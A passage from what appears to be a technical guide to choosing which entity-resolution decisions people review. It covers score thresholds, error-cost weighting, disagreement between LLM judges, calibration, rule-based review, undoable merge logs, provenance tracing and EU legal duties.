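In the earlier example with 10 million candidate pairs, the matcher accepted 144,500. A clerk who checks 60 pairs an hour would need about 2,400 hours to read them all, well over a year of full-time work. The 9.86 million rejected pairs would take another 164,000 hours. The operator therefore has to choose which decisions people review, and any error outside that selection stays in the data.

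A random sample is the right way to estimate the error rate, but a slow way to find errors. If 1 percent of the accepted matches are false, a clerk who checks one a minute in random order will find a false one about every 100 minutes.

### The middle of the score range

The traditional method, clerical review, sends people the pairs whose scores fall between Fellegi and Sunter's two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out where the thresholds should lie if scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80 percent of pairs with a score of 0.8 are true matches. Reviewing a pair with score *p* then prevents an average of *p* or 1 − *p* errors, whichever is smaller. Review prevents one error for every two pairs at a score of 0.5, and one for every hundred at 0.99.

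To make the fewest errors, the operator should review the pairs with scores closest to 0.5. To get the highest F1, the operator should review pairs with lower scores, because the best single threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the scores allow.

Muric and Minton applied their method to their company's own entity resolution system and calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3 percent of pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated F1 from the scores themselves, assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes. The result therefore reflects the system's confidence rather than its measured accuracy. Reviewing 3 percent of 10 million candidate pairs would still mean 300,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours at one minute each.

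The method's printed objective counts only the true matches found, so a program could maximise it by accepting every pair. The published curves use F1, which penalises false matches too. Anyone who copies the method should also check which measure their program maximises.

### The cost of being wrong

To account for how much damage an error would do, which the score doesn't measure, the operator can multiply that damage by the probability of the error. In the market with 15 suppliers, wrongly merging the two largest added 600 points to the Herfindahl index. If the matcher gives that merge a score of 0.98, the expected damage is 0.02 × 600 = 12 points. Wrongly merging two suppliers with 0.1 percent of the market each would add 0.02 points, so at a score of 0.5 the expected damage is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 points. Clerical review would select the second match and skip the first, although the first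 has 1,200 times the expected damage.

When nobody knows how much harm a wrong merge would do, the operator can rank proposed merges by the product of the two cluster sizes, which is the number of false pairs a wrong merge would create, and have people check the top of the list. Ignoring the model's confidence score is safer for large clusters, because Han and colleagues found that models become more confident in false matches as a cluster grows.

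Contradictions inside a cluster, which *TransClean* looks for, are another useful signal, and finding them takes no human labels.

OpenSanctions also sets priorities by how lists are used. A team member explains in *False negatives*, a discussion on its public forum, that the main sanctions lists of NATO countries get more human attention than lists with no regulatory significance.

### Disagreement between models

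An operator can also run two models and review the cases where they disagree. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, tested this on 2,000 payment records, which often contain a garbled merchant name. Experts had already labelled the right answers. Each model saw about 20 possible merchants per record and either chose one or answered "no match". The system treated a low-confidence choice as "no match" and accepted an answer only if both models gave it.

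| Outcome | Records | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both models chose the same merchant | 938 | 5 |
| Both models found no match | 695 | 46 |
| Sent to review | 367 | – |

The models' agreement was very reliable when they named the same merchant, but much less so when they agreed that there was none. At least one model had the right answer in 358 of the 367 records sent to review, but the 51 errors that both models shared would never reach a reviewer.

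The same review time might have left fewer errors if people had used it differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger commercial model, decided 1,983 of the records itself and left 17 for review. It chose the wrong merchant 22 times and wrongly answered "no match" 46 times. Suppose people also checked a random 350 of its 726 "no match" answers, for the same total of 367 reviews. If they made no mistakes, they would find about 22 of the 46 wrong "no match" answers. That would leave 46 errors of both kinds in the file, compared with 51 for the pair of smaller models. However, the smaller models run on the company's own computers, which matters for confidential payment data.

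A program can also make mistakes by treating doubt about a match as evidence against it. When Huang and colleagues raised the confidence required for a choice to 0.86 for both kinds of answer, 64 more records were labeled "no match", and 40 of those labels were wrong. A doubtful match should go to a reviewer instead.

OpenSanctions also uses two models now, according to *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). One proposes a decision about a candidate pair, and the other, instructed to act as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the first model proposed merging two records of Chinese politicians with the same name, birth month and ethnicity. The second flagged the match because one record listed the politician in the Ningxia delegation and the other in the Gansu delegation.

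Each type of list has its own written instructions. Those for terrorist groups, for example, include a warning against merging the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA. Previously, analysts reviewed by hand every pair that lacked perfect evidence, and most of the less obvious duplicates stayed unmerged. OpenSanctions reports that the database now has fewer split records but gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often both models accept a false match.

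### Errors that never reach the queue

Every method based on uncertainty misses some errors. In 43 of the 46 wrong "no match" cases in the merchant study, neither model had named a merchant, so no confidence threshold could have flagged them. Repeated runs miss such errors too. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) describes answers that were wrong every time and so had an uncertainty of zero.

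Small matching models also make errors with high confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six matching data sets. Nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, including many for pairs it misclassified, even on data sets where its F1 was only about 0.83 to 0.91.

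The usual measure of calibration can hide confident errors. Researchers calculate it by sorting pairs into narrow score ranges, comparing the average score in each range with the actual share of matches, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs. On the Abt–Buy product data, the average gap was only 0.02, because most pairs are easy non-matches with scores near zero. In the worst range, the gap was 0.93. That range may have held only a few pairs, but a reviewer would want to find even a few confident errors.

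Reviewers therefore need another way to choose which confident decisions to check. They can review the merges where a mistake would do the most harm, plus a random sample of the rest. In one Austrian example from OpenSanctions, a similarity formula gave two records of deputy village councillors a score of 0.97. A language model rejected the match because one record was for Schlins and the other for Schruns. With a score that high, the pair would probably have passed through clerical review without anyone reading it.

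### Making the scores usable

An operator can calibrate scores with a checked sample. In the earlier sample of rejected pairs, clerks found 90 true matches among 500 pairs with scores between 0.3 and 0.5. A pair in that range therefore has about an 18 percent chance of being a match, and the operator should use this figure when deciding what to review.

Temperature scaling does something similar with a single number, *T*. The program converts each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by *T* and converts the result back to a score. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Kamsteeg and colleagues reduced the average calibration gap by up to 24 percent this way. The method doesn't change the order of the pairs, so a clerk who starts with the scores closest to 0.5 still reviews them in the same order. The new scores only help the clerk decide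 how far down the list to go.

Calibration also depends on the share of true matches. Suppose half the pairs in the test file are matches, and a pair with a certain score has a 90 percent probability of being a match, or odds of 9 to 1. In a file where 1 percent of pairs are matches, the odds before looking at the score are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If the score is equally informative in both files, a pair with that score now has odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 percent.

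The software package fuzzylink produces match probabilities from a language model's plain yes-or-no answers. It works in a loop:

1. It converts each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for names with similar meanings, and calculates how close the names in each pair are in meaning and in spelling.
2. A language model labels the 500 pairs whose embeddings are closest.
3. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, learns from these labels how the two similarities relate to the probability of a match.
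4. The language model labels 100 more pairs, mostly ones with probabilities near 0.5, and the program fits the regression again. It repeats this until no probability changes by more than 0.01.

The embeddings help with pairs that can be spelled quite differently, such as a nickname and a legal name. The regression gives every pair a probability, even though the language model labels only a few.

The developer tested the package by linking candidates for local office in California to the voter register. People checked the 770 proposed matches in three counties and found 32 false ones. The false matches had a median probability of 22 percent, compared with 58 percent for the true ones. A clerk who checked only the 188 least probable matches would have found more than half of the errors. Of the 32 false matches, 26 involved Asian, Hispanic or African American names, a disproportionate share.

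These probabilities are good for ranking matches, but they don't measure the share of accepted matches that are correct. The true matches had a median probability of 58 percent, so their average can't have been more than 79 percent, yet about 96 percent of all accepted matches were correct. The regression is also trained on the language model's labels, so it estimates how likely the model is to answer "yes". If the model always wrongly answers "yes" for a certain kind of name, the regression gives those wrong matches a high probability.

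### Reviewing rules instead of pairs

People can cover more decisions if each check settles many of them. *Disambiguate Entity Matching using Large Language Models through Relation Discovery* (Huang, 2024) describes an interview with an analyst who used a language model to match purchased items to a database of carbon emissions. The analyst still had too many matches to review one by one. Many items were nearly alike, and the analyst wanted each check to carry over to the next similar item.

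Pavani and colleagues at Walmart do this with written rules. A language model drafts the rules, and an expert refines them over three to five rounds. The model then labels pairs by these rules, and the expert reviews the low-confidence labels and corrects the rules where needed. For example, two restaurants in a food court can share an address and a phone number, so the expert adds a rule that a shared phone number alone isn't enough for a match. One such rule can prevent thousands of false matches. Pavani and colleagues don't measure how many hours the experts spent.

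Some rules override the small matcher. On the restaurant benchmark, rejecting pairs with conflicting identifiers raised the share of records that belong to their cluster's main entity from 53 to 84 percent. The engineers also advise looking at the finished clusters before adjusting anything. If the largest clusters mix entities, the pipeline needs stricter rules. If records that belong together are in separate clusters, blocking is the first thing to check.

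Rules can be wrong too, but people can read them to look for mistakes. The published example for restaurants sends a pair to review if one field conflicts and at least two fields of "high" importance agree. However, it ranks only the address as high. No pair could meet this condition unless the name and phone number, which it ranks as "critical", also count. A reader can notice this in a minute, but its effect on five million records would be hard to see.

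Inferring decisions from other decisions saves even more work but can multiply mistakes. In 2021, analysts at OpenSanctions made 34,600 decisions by hand in eight weeks, which would take almost 580 hours at 60 an hour. According to OpenSanctions' *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021), they could infer another 300,000 non-matches from the 31,000 positive decisions by assuming that sources such as the US sanctions list contain no duplicates. If such a list contains a duplicate, the inferred non-match is a silent error.

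### Storing links apart from records

Reviewers will miss some errors, so the operator also needs to be able to undo a merge. OpenSanctions designed its database to allow this. It stores each value as a separate statement with its source and date, such as the name given in a US list record on 3 October 2021. A separate table stores the decisions about which records describe the same entity, including decisions that records do not match. The program combines the records only when it exports the data. To undo a merge, an analyst changes the decision and exports the data again.

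OpenSanctions' *Identifiers and de-duplication* describes how the source records also keep their own identifiers, which differ from those of the combined entities. This would help in the supplier example, where a clerk enters a new £10,000 payment after the false merge. If the system attaches the payment to N2 or S1 rather than the merged supplier, the payment goes to the right company when the two are separated.

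The operator also needs a log of every change. For the three supplier records, it could look like this:

| Entry | Decision | Before | After | Made by | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair the name in S1 | Tarnbrook Valvs | Tarnbrook Valves | Model A, prompt 3 | – |
| 2 | Repair the town in S1 | Newcastle | Newcastle upon Tyne | Model A, prompt 3 | – |
| 3 | Compare N2 with S1 | – | Candidate pair | Blocking rule 2 | 2 |
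| 4 | Match N2 with S1 | Separate | Linked | Model B, prompt 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Add up the payments | £25,000 and £30,000 | £55,000 | Merge rule 1 | 4 |

Each entry should also include the date, the exact model version, the full input the model received, its answer and any score. Running the same prompt again can't replace this record, because companies change and retire their models. If N2 turns out not to belong in a growing cluster, the operator can search the logged inputs for every decision where N2 was listed as a member, and start checking there.

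### Undoing the false match

Suppose the southern clerk notices that S1 belongs with N1. If the operator reverses only entry 4, S1 is separate again, but the wrong town remains. The next run will compare N2 with S1 and probably link them again.

The operator should therefore reverse entry 2 and have the program rerun entries 3 to 5, which depend on it. The town reverts to "Newcastle", which differs from both full names, so the blocking rule produces no candidate pair and S1 becomes a separate record. The total for Tarnbrook Valve Services returns to the correct £25,000. The total for Tarnbrook Valves is still £40,000 instead of £70,000, because the rerun removes the false match but doesn't find the true one.

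The clerk therefore has to add three decisions: the correct town, a match between S1 and N1, and a non-match between S1 and N2. Later runs must keep these fixed, or the model could repeat its error next month and undo the clerk's work.

The program then has to recalculate everything that used the merged record, such as the buyer's ranking of suppliers. To do this, the operator needs a list of the reports and files that used each version of the data. Someone still has to tell any buyer who has already called the wrong company.

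Errors take less work to find before anyone uses the data. When engineers change a model, prompt or rule, they can run the new version on a copy of the file and compare its clusters with the current ones. If 600 of 80,000 clusters change, a clerk can review them all in ten hours at a minute each. This reveals new errors but misses any that both versions share.

### Tracing an answer to its evidence

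The log records the model's input, but not which part of it affected the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a method that looks for a small part of the input from which the same model gives the same answer. One of its applications is a database of police records, where journalists need the names of officers who used force and the source files can be dozens of pages long.

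BLIP divides the text into about 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer. It adds blocks until the model gives the original answer again, then removes sentences as long as the answer stays the same. Removing any one of the remaining sentences would change the answer. According to Lin and colleagues, this costs an amount comparable to asking the original question, whereas testing a 9,000-token document one sentence at a time cost over 100 times as much.

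Asking the model for its evidence is less reliable. When the researchers asked three models, including GPT-4o, to list the sentences an answer was based on, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 53 to 74 percent of cases on average.

Showing a model only the value it repaired, without the rest of the row, could reveal that the repair was a guess. If the model still returns "Newcastle upon Tyne" when it sees only "Newcastle", it didn't need anything else in the row to make the repair. A program could send such repairs to a reviewer.

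BLIP is less suited to match decisions. Lin and colleagues warn that its results are less useful when an answer depends on something being absent, and a match often depends on the absence of a conflict. If a model wrongly matches two men who have the same name but different fathers, the smallest input that produces the wrong "yes" might be just the two men's names. A reviewer who saw only those would miss the fathers' names, which prove the match false. BLIP also doesn't test whether an answer is true, since a wrong answer can be as reproducible as a right one.

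### How much checking a use needs

For a mailing list, a missed match usually means that someone gets two letters, and a false match usually means that someone gets none. It is probably enough for a person to check a sample of a few hundred matches and keep a copy of the original file, unless the letters contain something private, such as medical results.

A research data set needs more documentation but not necessarily more corrections. Researchers can tolerate some false links if they know how common the errors are and whether some groups have more of them. The operator should therefore use the review time to check a sample that covers all the important groups, and pass on the scores, the unmatched records and the pipeline version.

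In sanctions and benefits decisions, a correct average doesn't help the person whose payment is wrongly stopped. Suppose an agency compares a million benefit claimants with a death register and finds 2,000 matches. If 99 percent of the matches are correct, the agency would stop paying 20 living people. A person can check all 2,000 matches before any payment stops, which takes about 33 hours at one minute per match, or 500 hours at 15 minutes per match. The reviewer should see the original records, and the claimant should have a quick way to object.

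Missed matches are harder to catch by review, since nobody can read all the rejected pairs. OpenSanctions therefore lets its rule-based matcher let through many false candidates. When Smith and colleagues tested it at a threshold of 0.15, it missed fewer than 1 percent of the true matches but wrongly accepted more than half of the non-matching pairs.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Under Article 5, whoever decides why and how to process the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what the data are for. Article 16 lets people demand corrections to data about them. When data are corrected, Article 19 requires that everyone who received them be told, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate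 effort. An organisation that can't split a merged record or trace where it went will struggle to meet these duties.

The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It protects living people, not companies, so it covers a record of a self-employed plumber but not one of Tarnbrook Valves Ltd.

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems or have them developed, to manage the quality of their training, validation and testing data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 14 requires providers to design the system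 so that people can oversee it, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A program that only merges duplicate records will often fall outside these rules. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its introduction gives the example of detecting duplicates among a large number of applications. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. If a provider trains a high-risk system on a merged table, Article 10 applies to that table even if the matcher that produced it was exempt.

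A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The accuracy duties in the GDPR have applied since 2018.
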